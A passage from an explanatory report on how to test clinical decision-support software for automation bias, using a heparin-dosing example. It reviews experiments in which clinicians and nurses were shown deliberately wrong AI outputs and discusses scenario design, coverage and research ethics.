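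*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a robot that assists with breast imaging and describes turning the findings into requirements that engineers can test, such as a confirmation step or a time limit. For the heparin software, one requirement might be that nurses do not start the pump at a rate based on a weight that contradicts the bed scale.

According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), STPA is labour-intensive, depends on experts and is used mainly in fields such as aviation. Analysts also have to repeat it when they add a safeguard, because the safeguard can itself cause harm. For example, a pump limit of 2,500 units an hour would block the overdose but would also block the correct rate for the patient who weighs 176 kg.

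### The safe response and the evidence for it

For each hazard, the designers write down which responses count as safe. They should define these responses as actions, because a nurse can notice an error and still fail to correct it. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a similar failure in a test of ChatGPT on chemistry problems with planted errors. In one case, the chatbot recognised a unit error but kept a conclusion that the correction invalidated. Similarly, a nurse might see that 176 kg is wrong, guess that the patient weighs 100 kg and set the pump to 1,800. The designers should record that she detected the error and score her response as unsafe.

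The clinician must also be able to detect a planted error from information that the scenario provides or lets her obtain, using knowledge that people in her job have. Otherwise, the acceptance rate for wrong outputs would count clinicians who could not have found the error along with those who did not check.

The information does not have to be on the screen. A scenario with no bed-scale reading in the record is still fair if the nurse can weigh the patient. On a real ward she can also see the patient, and few people would mistake a man of 80 kg for one of 176 kg. Without a photograph or description, a written case lacks that clue, so nurses may catch fewer weight errors in the test than they would on the ward.

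A simple check is to give the case to ten nurses, tell them it contains an error and let them take as long as they like. If all ten find it, a nurse who misses it in the real test probably did not look, or looked without taking in what she saw. If only four find it, the scenario is a poor test of automation bias. The manufacturer still has to change the product to deal with the hazard, because four out of ten under ideal conditions is strong evidence that a nurse's review will not control it.

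### Ranking by harm and choosing working conditions

A full analysis of even a small product can produce more hazards than anyone can test. The designers rank them by how much harm each could cause and how long someone else would take to notice it. If the next clotting test is due in six hours, the weight error could give the patient an extra 10,368 units before the test reveals it. A rate that is 2% too high would do little harm in that time. Rarity is a weaker reason to leave out a hazard, because an error's frequency is a separate part of the safety argument.

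Nuclear engineers had already faced the problem of choosing which working conditions to test. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711, Revision 3)* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out how US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff review the human factors work of companies that apply to build or run reactors. That work includes testing operating crews in a simulated control room. Crews cannot rehearse every possible accident, so the designers select a sample of conditions.

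According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), the review model lists 15 attributes to sample, grouped into plant conditions, personnel tasks and situational factors. For heparin, the three groups could become the patient's condition, the nurse's tasks and the state of the ward. An earlier paper, O'Hara and Wachtel's *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, gives examples of situational factors, including fatigue, sudden changes in workload and having to override an automatic system. It also recommends "error-forcing contexts", which are situations designed to bring out errors of thinking.

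Difficult conditions are worth looking for because passing an easy test proves little. According to an NRC report on validation, a test can show only that a design withstood a particular challenge, not that it will perform acceptably in all circumstances. At a workshop described by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the cognitive engineer Emilie Roth recommended starting from a critical action and asking experts what could make it hard. Nurses who give heparin might answer that checking a patient's weight is hard when the patient has just arrived from another hospital, the bed has no scale and the pharmacy has closed.

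The nuclear model transfers only partly to clinical software. The French utility EDF told the same workshop that it typically uses 5 to 10 scenarios lasting three to four hours each, with at least three crews. A heparin decision takes minutes, so clinical testers can run many more cases. But they have more variation to cover, because a dosing product may run in hundreds of hospitals with different record systems, while a control room belongs to one plant.

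### The panel and the pilot

An independent panel then sets the correct answer for each case. For heparin, it might consist of a haematologist, two pharmacists and two ward nurses, none of whom works for the manufacturer. The panel should first see the case without the AI output, because experts can follow wrong advice too. Each member writes an answer alone before the group compares answers.

Disagreement among panel members is useful at this stage. If three would stop the infusion at once and two would call a physician first, the designers can accept both responses or rewrite the case. If the panel cannot agree on whether the recommendation is wrong, the designers should drop the case, because the acceptance rate would mostly measure differences of clinical opinion.

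It is less clear how far the manufacturer's own engineers should take part. EDF involves designers early in defining scenarios to keep the tests running smoothly, while the workshop's recommendations include a validation team independent of the design team. Engineers know best where the model is weak, but they also have the most to gain from an easy test. The two approaches can be reconciled if engineers contribute the failures they know about and outsiders choose the final scenarios and the scoring.

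A few clinicians work through the scenarios in the pilot and do not take part in the main test. The designers check that the software displays the planted error, that the phone rings on time, that the nurses find the case believable and that the measurements do not reveal the error. O'Hara and Wachtel warn that questions asked during a scenario can direct people to information they would not otherwise have sought. For example, asking the nurse halfway through which weight the software used would ruin the weight scenario.

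### The weight scenario in full

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The patient receives 2.2 times the intended dose of heparin |
| Patient | A 58-year-old man who weighs 80 kg and has a clot in a deep leg vein; no bleeding, normal platelets; a physician has ordered heparin at 18 units/kg/h |
| Record | The weight field, which is in kilograms, says 176; this morning's bed-scale reading of 80 kg is on the nursing page |
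| AI output | "Recommended rate: 3,168 units/h", with "Weight used: 176 kg" in smaller type below |
| Working conditions | Last two hours of a night shift; three other patients; a phone call about one of them a minute after the nurse opens the recommendation; a pharmacist on duty |
| How the nurse can detect the error | The bed-scale reading is two clicks away; she can see a photograph of the patient, reweigh him or call the pharmacist |
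| Safe responses | Confirms the weight and starts at 1,440; or holds the start while she reweighs the patient or calls the pharmacist or physician |
| Unsafe responses | Starts at 3,168; reduces the rate without correcting the weight; leaves the patient untreated without telling anyone |
| End | The nurse starts the pump, passes the decision to someone else or reaches the ten-minute limit |
| Measurements | Rate on the pump, pages opened and calls made; questions only afterwards |

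Holding the start counts as safe only if the nurse does something to resolve the doubt.

### Three more scenarios

In the missing-warning scenario, the same patient has been on heparin for seven days. Heparin sometimes triggers an immune reaction in which the number of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots, falls sharply while dangerous new clots develop. His platelet count has dropped from 240 to 110 billion per litre. The software recommends continuing at 1,440 units an hour and shows no warning. The rate is right for his weight, so a nurse who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. The safe response is to have a physician review the treatment before continuing. The nurse may also have to stop the infusion while she waits, depending on what the panel decides.

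The laboratory page would probably flag a count of 110 as low, and the scenario would then test whether nurses notice the flag. A fall from 400 to 180 is just as steep, but 180 is within the usual normal range, so the page might not flag it, and nurses would then have to compare the counts themselves. Using both versions would show how much the safety of the workflow depends on the laboratory's flag.

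The old-result scenario depends on the order of events. The hospital aims for a clotting time of 60 to 80 seconds. At 2 a.m. the result was 48 seconds, so the nurse on duty raised the heparin rate from 1,440 to 1,600. At 8 a.m. a new sample gave 96 seconds, so the blood is now clotting too slowly. The software still uses the 2 a.m. result and recommends another increase, to 1,760. The nurse can detect the error from the time printed beside the result and from the newer value on the laboratory page. She should reduce or pause the infusion as the hospital's protocol directs, or call someone who can decide. Staying at 1,600 avoids the software's error but leaves the patient with too much heparin, so the panel has to decide in advance whether that response is acceptable.

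In the correct-but-unusual scenario, the recommendation is again 3,168 units an hour, but the patient does weigh 176 kg. The bed scale shows the same weight, and the hospital's protocol sets no upper limit on the rate. The nurse should confirm the weight and start the infusion. The nurse can also safely call the pharmacist, who will confirm the rate. Cutting the rate to a more familiar 1,440 units an hour would give this patient only about 8 units per kilogram per hour, less than half of what he needs.

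The last case and the weight scenario form a matched pair. They show the same recommendation screen and differ only in the patient's true weight. A nurse who always accepts passes one and fails the other, as does a nurse who always rejects. Lavinda also paired a sound chemistry case with copies meant to differ from it in exactly one fact. This rule is easy to break by accident, and three of the five altered cases in that pilot also changed a label or other wording. If the heparin designers also made the 176 kg patient older, they couldn't tell whether nurses had reacted to his weight or his age.

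### Covering combinations of conditions

The same four outputs can appear under many conditions. Suppose the designers choose four more factors: workload (three levels), the location of the information that settles the case (two places), the time in the shift (two points), and whether a pharmacist is on duty. Together with the four outputs, these factors give 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations, which is too many to write, review and run.

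Software testers often use pairwise coverage to reduce such a list. They choose cases so that every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Here the four outputs and three workloads form 12 pairs, and one scenario can cover only one of them, so the set needs at least 12 scenarios. The following 12 are enough to cover all the other pairs too:

| | AI output | Workload | Deciding information | Point in shift | Pharmacist |
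|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong weight | One patient | Same screen | Start | Off duty |
| 2 | Wrong weight | Four patients | Same screen | End | On duty |
| 3 | Wrong weight | Four patients and a phone call | Another page | Start | On duty |
| 4 | Missing warning | One patient | Same screen | End | On duty |
| 5 | Missing warning | Four patients | Another page | Start | On duty |
| 6 | Missing warning | Four patients and a phone call | Same screen | End | Off duty |
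| 7 | Old result | One patient | Another page | End | On duty |
| 8 | Old result | Four patients | Same screen | Start | Off duty |
| 9 | Old result | Four patients and a phone call | Another page | Start | Off duty |
| 10 | Correct but unusual | One patient | Another page | Start | Off duty |
| 11 | Correct but unusual | Four patients | Another page | End | Off duty |
| 12 | Correct but unusual | Four patients and a phone call | Same screen | End | On duty |

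Pairwise coverage does not guarantee that any given set of three conditions occurs together. In this table, no scenario combines a wrong weight, the correct reading on another page, and no pharmacist to call, which may well be the most dangerous situation. The five factors produce 164 combinations of three conditions. Each scenario covers 10 of them, so any 12 scenarios must miss at least 44. Designers should therefore add the combinations that the hazard analysis ranks as most harmful, even though the pairs in them are already covered. The weight scenario written out above, with its phone call at the end of a night shift, is one such addition.

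The method also misses factors that nobody listed, such as a bedside computer that keeps logging the nurse out. It is better suited to software than to people, because one run usually shows how a conventional program handles a given input, while nurses may respond differently to the same scenario. Each scenario therefore needs enough participants to estimate how often a given response occurs. The number required depends on the claim the manufacturer wants to make.

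One nurse does not have to do all 12 scenarios. O'Hara and Wachtel recommend giving each crew a balanced selection and varying the order, so that the easy ones do not always come first.

### Choices that let automation bias appear

Two teams could run the weight scenario with the same software and get very different acceptance rates, because the design of the session affects how carefully nurses check. The table lists settings that would tend to hide automation bias and alternatives the heparin team might choose.

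| Design choice | Setting likely to hide automation bias | Setting for the heparin test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong outputs | Half of the recommendations are wrong | 2 of 20 are wrong |
| Opening cases | The first recommendation is wrong | At least eight correct ones come first |
| Plausibility of the error | 14,400 units/h, from an extra zero | 3,168 units/h, from a confusion of units |
| Time pressure | No limit | The time that nurses take on the ward |
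| Effort of checking | All the data on one sheet | The bed-scale reading stays two clicks away |
| Order of decisions | The nurse writes down her own rate first | She sees the recommendation first, as in normal use |
| Instructions | "Find the errors in these recommendations" | "Treat these patients as you would on your ward. The software can be wrong." |

The share of wrong outputs is the hardest part of a scenario set to get right. If the product is right 95% of the time, a nurse would have to work through about 60 cases to encounter three errors. Few hospitals could release staff for that long, so designers raise the share of errors, which gives the nurse more reason to be suspicious than she would have on the ward. Her response to the first planted error is the most informative, because once she has caught one she is likely to check the rest more closely. The analysis should report that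 response separately, and the position of the first error should vary from nurse to nurse.

Starting a test with a run of correct recommendations gives nurses the kind of experience that leads people to trust a reliable product. But this can't reproduce months of daily use, so even a careful test may underestimate how much an experienced user relies on the software.

The hazard analysis should determine how plausible the errors in the scenarios are. Almost any nurse would question 14,400 units an hour, so a test that used only this error would make the product look safer than it is. Estimating the 80 kg patient's weight as 88 kg gives 1,584 units an hour, an error that is hard to notice but much less harmful. Testing a range of errors shows how wrong a recommendation has to be before nurses catch it. Joint Activity Testing, described in the next section, is based on this kind of variation.

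The effort of checking matters because a paper case with every fact on one page takes almost no effort to check. The order of decisions also matters, because a nurse who has already calculated 1,440 will see at once that 3,168 conflicts with it. If the product requires her to enter her own rate first, the test should too. If it does not, adding the step would test a safer workflow than the one the manufacturer sells. A separate control arm can measure how nurses perform unaided.

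Testers' remarks can undermine a scenario even if the rest of it is well designed. In Lavinda's pilot, ChatGPT found three of the five planted errors when given a routine request, and the other two after being told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, but not what. A chatbot's behavior doesn't show how nurses would behave, but a similar hint could easily prompt a person to look again. Hints can also be accidental, such as a pause from the tester playing the pharmacist on the phone. O'Hara and Wachtel recommend detailed scripts and, where possible, a double-blind procedure, in which neither the participants nor the testers know which cases contain errors.

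Test conditions can also be too harsh. If testers told nurses that the software was never wrong and allowed them 15 seconds per patient, most would probably accept the overdose, and the testers would learn little about real wards. The best starting point for each setting is how the hospital will use the product. Designers can then make one condition harder at a time to see where performance breaks down.

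### Deception and debriefing

If nurses know exactly where the errors are, the test cannot show whether they would have caught them, so testers have to withhold some information. They can do this without lying by telling participants that the study concerns how nurses work with dosing software, that the software can be wrong, and that the testers will explain some details afterwards. Participants can then consent to not knowing everything in advance. An ethics committee should review the plan, including the reasons for keeping the errors secret.

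False statements about accuracy are harder to defend. Telling nurses that the software is 99% accurate, when the designers have made 10% of its recommendations wrong, might produce more realistic trust, but it deceives them about what the study judges them on. Even a true figure from the manufacturer's records could mislead them if the session contains many more errors than normal use. Telling nurses only that the software can be wrong avoids both problems. It may make them slightly more careful than they would be at work, and the report of the results should mention this.

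The patients must be fictional, and the test must run on a copy of the record system that cannot send orders to a real pharmacy or pump. Hospitals should not receive individual nurses' results, because a nurse who fears for her job will check everything twice, and one who accepted a planted overdose should not face discipline for an error that the designers made easy to make.

The testers should debrief the nurse on the same day. They go through every planted error with her, show her the correct answer and explain where she could have found it. This matters for patients too, since a nurse who leaves believing that 3,168 units an hour is a normal rate for an 80 kg man could repeat the mistake on her next shift. The testers should also explain why they kept the errors secret and let her withdraw her data. They can then ask what she noticed and why she acted as she did, which might reveal that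 she saw the 176 and assumed someone had already checked it. Before she leaves, they should ask her not to describe the cases to colleagues who have not yet taken part.

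## Experiments with wrong image readings, risk scores and alerts

Much of the controlled evidence on automation bias comes from experiments with short outputs, such as a category on a scan, a risk percentage or a drug alert. The results range from a fall of almost half in experts' accuracy to almost no change in their answers. Test designers need to know why the results differ so much.

### Alerts, mammograms and biased models before 2025

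In the 2017 prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 medical students worked through nine scenarios on simulated software. The alerts were correct in some scenarios and wrong or missing in others, and control scenarios had no alerts at all. Missing alerts increased omission errors by 24.5% to 33.3% over the control scenarios, depending on the task. When the software showed a false alert, 51.7% to 65.8% of students made a commission error.

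The researchers also made some tasks more complex and interrupted students during others, but neither change affected automation bias. This casts doubt on an assumption scenario designers tend to make, that a phone call in the middle of a task will bring out errors. An interruption during a longer task on a real ward might still have an effect.

*ChatGPT in Medical Education* (Nguyen, 2024) gives different error rates for this experiment, 86.6% when the software was inaccurate and 58.8% when it was accurate. These cannot be the shares of prescribing errors that students missed, because that would mean students missed more errors with correct alerts than with no alerts, when they missed about half.

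In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious the image looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
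|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

This table gives only an upper limit on how often radiologists accepted wrong AI suggestions, because a radiologist can also choose a wrong category that differs from the AI's. The limit is 80.2% for the inexperienced group and 54.5% for the very experienced group. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, uses a more direct measure, counting automation bias only when the trainee's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion.

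The 60-point gap also comes from comparing images with right and wrong suggestions, not aided and unaided reading. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder, some of the gap would have existed without the AI, though difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, some with AI predictions and some without. The predictions came from either a standard model or one with a systematic bias, such as favouring pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Without AI predictions, clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of conditions correctly. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3.

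Systematic errors need their own scenarios because they repeatedly affect the same kind of patient. Heparin software that misreads weights only for patients transferred from one hospital would be dangerous for those patients despite its good overall accuracy.

### Joint Activity Testing

Most of these experiments compare right outputs with wrong ones, but real outputs also vary in how wrong they are. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing in 2020 to measure how people perform across that range. Testers choose cases on which the AI performs well, moderately or badly, have people work through them with and without the AI, and report the results separately for each level of AI performance.

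Most of the group's tests have had 20 to 30 participants. On 18 June 2025, they published a larger one in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025). It had 462 participants, of whom 450 were nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 were licensed nurses (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025).

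Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. The screen always showed demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. There were four versions of it:

- the patient's data alone;
- the data with the AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
- the data with AI annotations highlighting what was relevant to the patient's condition;
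- the data with both the estimate and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for the patients who turned out to be emergencies and low concern for the others.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

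A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers divide the change in concern by how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI, and the change can be larger than that baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses without AI give emergencies an average concern of 7 and other patients an average of 4. The researchers would then divide by the difference of 3 points.

A 60% improvement then raises the concern rating for an emergency patient by 1.8 points, from 7 to 8.8. A 100% loss lowers it by 3 points to 4, the same as for a patient who needs no urgent care. A 120% loss lowers it to 3.4, so the nurse is less worried about the emergency than she would normally be about a stable patient. The 120% figure does not mean that nurses made 120% more errors, and it cannot be converted into a number of missed emergencies.

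As in the NASA flight experiment, an average over all cases would conceal this loss. Suppose an AI gives its best predictions for 90% of patients and its most misleading ones for the other 10%. Using a gain of 60% and a loss of 110%, the average effect is

0.9 × 60% − 0.1 × 110% = 43% better

With these numbers, the average would turn negative only if more than 35% of predictions were misleading. A product that misleads nurses for one patient in three could therefore meet the acceptance criterion "nurses perform better on average with the AI than without it". The average also gives equal weight to too much worry about a stable patient and too little about a deteriorating one.

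According to AI Frontiers, the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy without AI, but nurses misclassified those same cases once they saw its misleading prediction. Multiplying the AI's error rate by the nurse's in a risk file would greatly underestimate the danger here, because that calculation assumes their errors are independent.

The participants also had the correct information in front of them throughout. Moving the bed-scale reading next to the recommended heparin rate might therefore not be enough, although 80 kg beside "176 kg" is a more obvious contradiction than a slow trend in a patient's vital signs.

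Morey, Rayo and Woods add that participants did not reliably recognise when the predictions were wrong. They think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, rather than that participants were lazy or deliberately left the judgement to the AI. This explanation is less certain than the result, because a concern rating records a nurse's conclusion but not the reasoning that led to it. If it is right, telling nurses to be careful would help little.

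The study included only twelve nurses, too few to show how experienced intensive-care staff would respond. Its ten cases are enough to compare good predictions with bad ones, but the results at the extremes may depend on the details of a few patients. Participants also rated their concern but did not have to act on it. On a ward, a nurse who was wrongly reassured might still visit the patient an hour later, or an alarm might bring her back sooner.

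### Explanations as a safeguard

Manufacturers often propose adding explanations to the software's output to prevent automation bias. In the Ohio State experiment, adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change the results. Annotations alone helped when the AI was right and harmed when it was wrong, as predictions did, but the effect was weaker. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations.

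Jabbour and colleagues reached a similar result with explanations that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased model, these could be areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which an alert clinician could have taken as a sign that the model was faulty. Clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 percentage points with the explanations, compared with 11.3 without them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

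Explanations may add little even when the AI is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

Testers can also plant an error in the explanation itself. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a test in which clinicians chose an insulin dose alone, then saw the AI's dose, then saw the same dose with an explanation the researchers had scrambled. Any change at the last step came from the explanation, because the recommended dose stayed the same. In the heparin test, designers could show 3,168 units an hour with "Weight used: 80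 kg" beneath it. A nurse who checked only the weight would find it correct and might start the pump.

### What readers do when the AI misses a cancer

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham experiment published in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI, then interpreted the same cases six weeks later with a commercial product that marks suspicious regions and scores each out of 100. The product was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases analyzed, missing 14 cancers and raising 14 false alarms.

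On the 14 cancers that the product missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39%, so the median reader went from finding 10 to finding 5 or 6. The readers were experienced. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that its ten readers from the NHS screening programme had a median of 14 years' experience.

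Surprisingly, readers did better with the AI on the false alarms, where the product had marked healthy tissue. They cleared a median of 39% of those cases with the AI, compared with 21% unaided. A low score beside a region may have reassured a reader who was already worried about it. In one normal mammogram that AuntMinnie reproduces, the product had marked three regions but scored them at only 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when reading unaided, and only two did so with the AI.

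Another possible explanation, which also affects the headline result, is that readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round. They would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women without following any particular output. The cancers that the product did find would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a general reluctance to recall should reduce readers' detection of those cancers too, while automation bias should not.

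The eye-tracking data are weak evidence of automation bias. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. Both differences are statistically significant but very small compared with the 32-percentage-point drop in detection.

In the eye-tracking study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), AI support improved radiologists' accuracy. With it, they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This search is efficient if the AI has marked the right places, but a cancer it missed could be in the part of the image that gets the least attention.

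### Dermatologists who kept to their own judgement

Experts do not always follow wrong advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) tested 223 dermatologists with an average of more than 15 years' experience. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". After each rating, the AI's answer appeared beside the slider, and the dermatologists could change their own. The researchers told them at the start that the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong in 5 of the 24 cases, in random order.

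The published counts allow a comparison of answers before and after the advice:

| | AI right (4,237 answers) | AI wrong (1,115 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the advice | 2,853 (67.3%) | 569 (51.0%) |
| Correct after seeing the advice | 2,986 (70.5%) | 490 (43.9%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 139 | 3 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 6 | 82 |

Wrong advice lowered the dermatologists' accuracy by about 7 percentage points, a small drop compared with the other experiments. Correct advice helped them only a little, and overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

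The dermatologists answered wrongly in 49% of these cases before seeing the AI's wrong advice and in 56% afterwards, so most of their errors did not come from the AI. Without the unaided answers, the 56% error rate would have looked like heavy reliance on the AI.

The dermatologists were not especially good at telling right advice from wrong. Küper and colleagues found that answers moved slightly further towards the advice when it was right. However, wrong advice led the dermatologists to abandon 82 of 569 correct judgements (14.4%), while right advice led them to correct 139 of 1,384 wrong ones (10.0%). Their reluctance to change their answers was the main protection against wrong advice in this experiment, but it also left 1,245 errors in place that the AI could have corrected.

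These numbers warrant caution because the researchers counted any slider position near the middle as incorrect, so some "wrong" answers were uncertain ones. They also chose the five misclassified lesions without regard to difficulty. The dermatologists saw only an image and could not examine the patient or read a history.

### Why the results differ

Part of the gap comes from measurement. Dratsch and colleagues compared accuracy on cases with right suggestions and cases with wrong ones. The same comparison in the dermatology data gives a difference of about 27 percentage points, but about 16 of those points existed before the dermatologists saw any advice, because the cases with wrong advice happened to be harder. Using the full difference would make the dermatologists look far more suggestible than they were. The mammography figures may also partly reflect differences in case difficulty.

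Expertise cannot fully explain the remaining difference. Although the Ohio State participants were mostly students, the Nottingham readers were experts, and their detection of the missed cancers still fell by 32 points.

The order of events seems a better explanation. Küper and colleagues had the dermatologists commit to an answer before the AI's advice appeared, and the first answer stayed visible on the slider. The doctor then had to decide whether to change her mind. The Nottingham readers had also judged the images unaided, but six weeks earlier, and in the second round they used the AI while reading. Someone who sees the AI's output while still forming a view may never notice a disagreement to resolve.

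Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first on their own and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of 7%. The effect was modest, as in the dermatology experiment, where participants also judged first.

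The task and how participants are introduced to the system may also matter. Dermatologists classify lesions by eye every day and may feel sure of what they see, while a nursing student judging whether a patient will deteriorate must combine many trends. Dratsch and colleagues gave participants ten correct suggestions first, whereas Küper and colleagues told participants that one answer in five would be wrong, and an error could come at any point.

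None of these experiments changed only the order, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving the same lesions to dermatologists from the same population and randomly assigning them to see the AI's answer before or after making their own judgment. An equivalent test of the heparin software would have half of the nurses enter their own rate before the recommendation appears. If far fewer of them accepted 3,168 units an hour than the other half, the manufacturer would have a good reason to build that step into the product.

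### Does experience protect?

Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions in most of the reading experiments, particularly when the AI raised a false alarm. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggestion that set the category too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a similar pattern in brain scans. The AI falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, and the share of readings rated "unremarkable" changed as follows:

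| Readers' experience | Without AI | With the AI's false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The whole experiment had only nine readers, so the last row describes a handful of people and not experts in general.

Experience seems to protect readers less against findings the AI misses than against its false alarms. The Nottingham readers' experience did not stop them from overlooking cancers that the AI had not marked. A plausible reason is that experts can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but have no mark to examine when the AI misses a cancer. A manufacturer that tests senior staff only with false alarms may therefore conclude too early that experience is enough to protect against the AI's errors.

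The more experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less, but they were not more accurate. Experienced doctors were harder to mislead partly because the AI influenced them less overall. Morey, Rayo and Woods also warn against substituting seniority for testing. They write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

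### Time pressure

FDA treats urgency as a reason to doubt that clinicians can review a recommendation independently, but there is little experimental evidence on this point. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent among pathologists, but seemed to make it more severe, because they relied more heavily on the wrong advice when they followed it. The study had 28 participants, so this result is only suggestive.

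Other experiments have imposed time limits without isolating their effect. In a 2021 trial described in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, doctors had two minutes to diagnose each written case, whether or not they saw the AI's list of likely diagnoses. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* adds that the list lacked the correct diagnosis in 8 of the 16 cases, so the trial could compare lists that included it with lists that did not.

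Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, came closer. They gave one group of nurses and physicians 45 seconds for each case and another group unlimited time. But the two groups also received different cases, so the researchers rightly draw no conclusion about the effect of the time limit.

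Their pilot shows another problem with time limits. Participants left 50 decisions unrecorded, and the researchers counted these as rejections. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or 50%. If all 50 unrecorded decisions had concerned wrong recommendations, the acceptance rate among actual decisions would have been 54%. The difference is small here, but in a hurried test with many timeouts, the same rule could credit clinicians with catching an error when they never reached a decision. The heparin test should record timeouts as a separate category.

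### How well the evidence supports each scenario feature

Most of the evidence in this section is what *Augmentation or erosion?* classes as a "signal", meaning a finding that rests on a single study or on a design such as a simulated reading experiment. The evidence also covers few tasks. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an October 2026 review, notes that nobody has yet shown sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live ultrasound scan. In the table, "moderate" means one large controlled experiment or two that agree, and "weak" means a small or indirect comparison.

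| Scenario feature | Evidence that it exposes automation bias | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misses a hazard that clinicians often find unaided | Students missed more prescribing errors than with no alerts (Lyell and colleagues); readers found 39% of missed cancers instead of 71% (AuntMinnie) | Moderate |
| A misleading risk score on a case that is easy unaided | Performance 96% to 120% worse than without AI (AI Frontiers) | Moderate; mostly students, ten cases |
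| A systematic error affecting one type of patient | Accuracy 11.3 percentage points below unaided (Jabbour and colleagues) | Moderate; written cases |
| A false alarm | Over half of students followed false drug alerts (Lyell and colleagues); inexperienced readers followed false marks on brain scans, but mammography readers cleared more false alarms with AI (AuntMinnie) | Mixed; may depend on how the alarm looks |
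| Inexperienced participants | Larger losses than among very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Moderate for false alarms, weak for missed findings |
| Advice that appears before the clinician has judged the case | Large effects in mammography; small ones where experts judged first (Küper and colleagues; Rosbach and colleagues) | Weak; no direct comparison of the two orders |
| A run of correct outputs at the start | Large losses after ten correct suggestions (Dratsch and colleagues) | Weak; no group without the run |
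| An explanation shown with the wrong output | Little or no protection (Jabbour and colleagues; AI Frontiers) | Moderate evidence that explanations do not remove the bias |
| Interruptions and complex tasks | No effect among students prescribing medicines (Lyell and colleagues) | Weak evidence against an effect |
| Time pressure | No more frequent, but possibly more severe (Rosbach and colleagues) | Weak |

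## Experiments with wrong written advice

A risk score or a mark on a scan is right or wrong as a whole, so testers can easily define a planted error and count how many people follow it. Language models, however, write paragraphs, which can be correct except for one detail.

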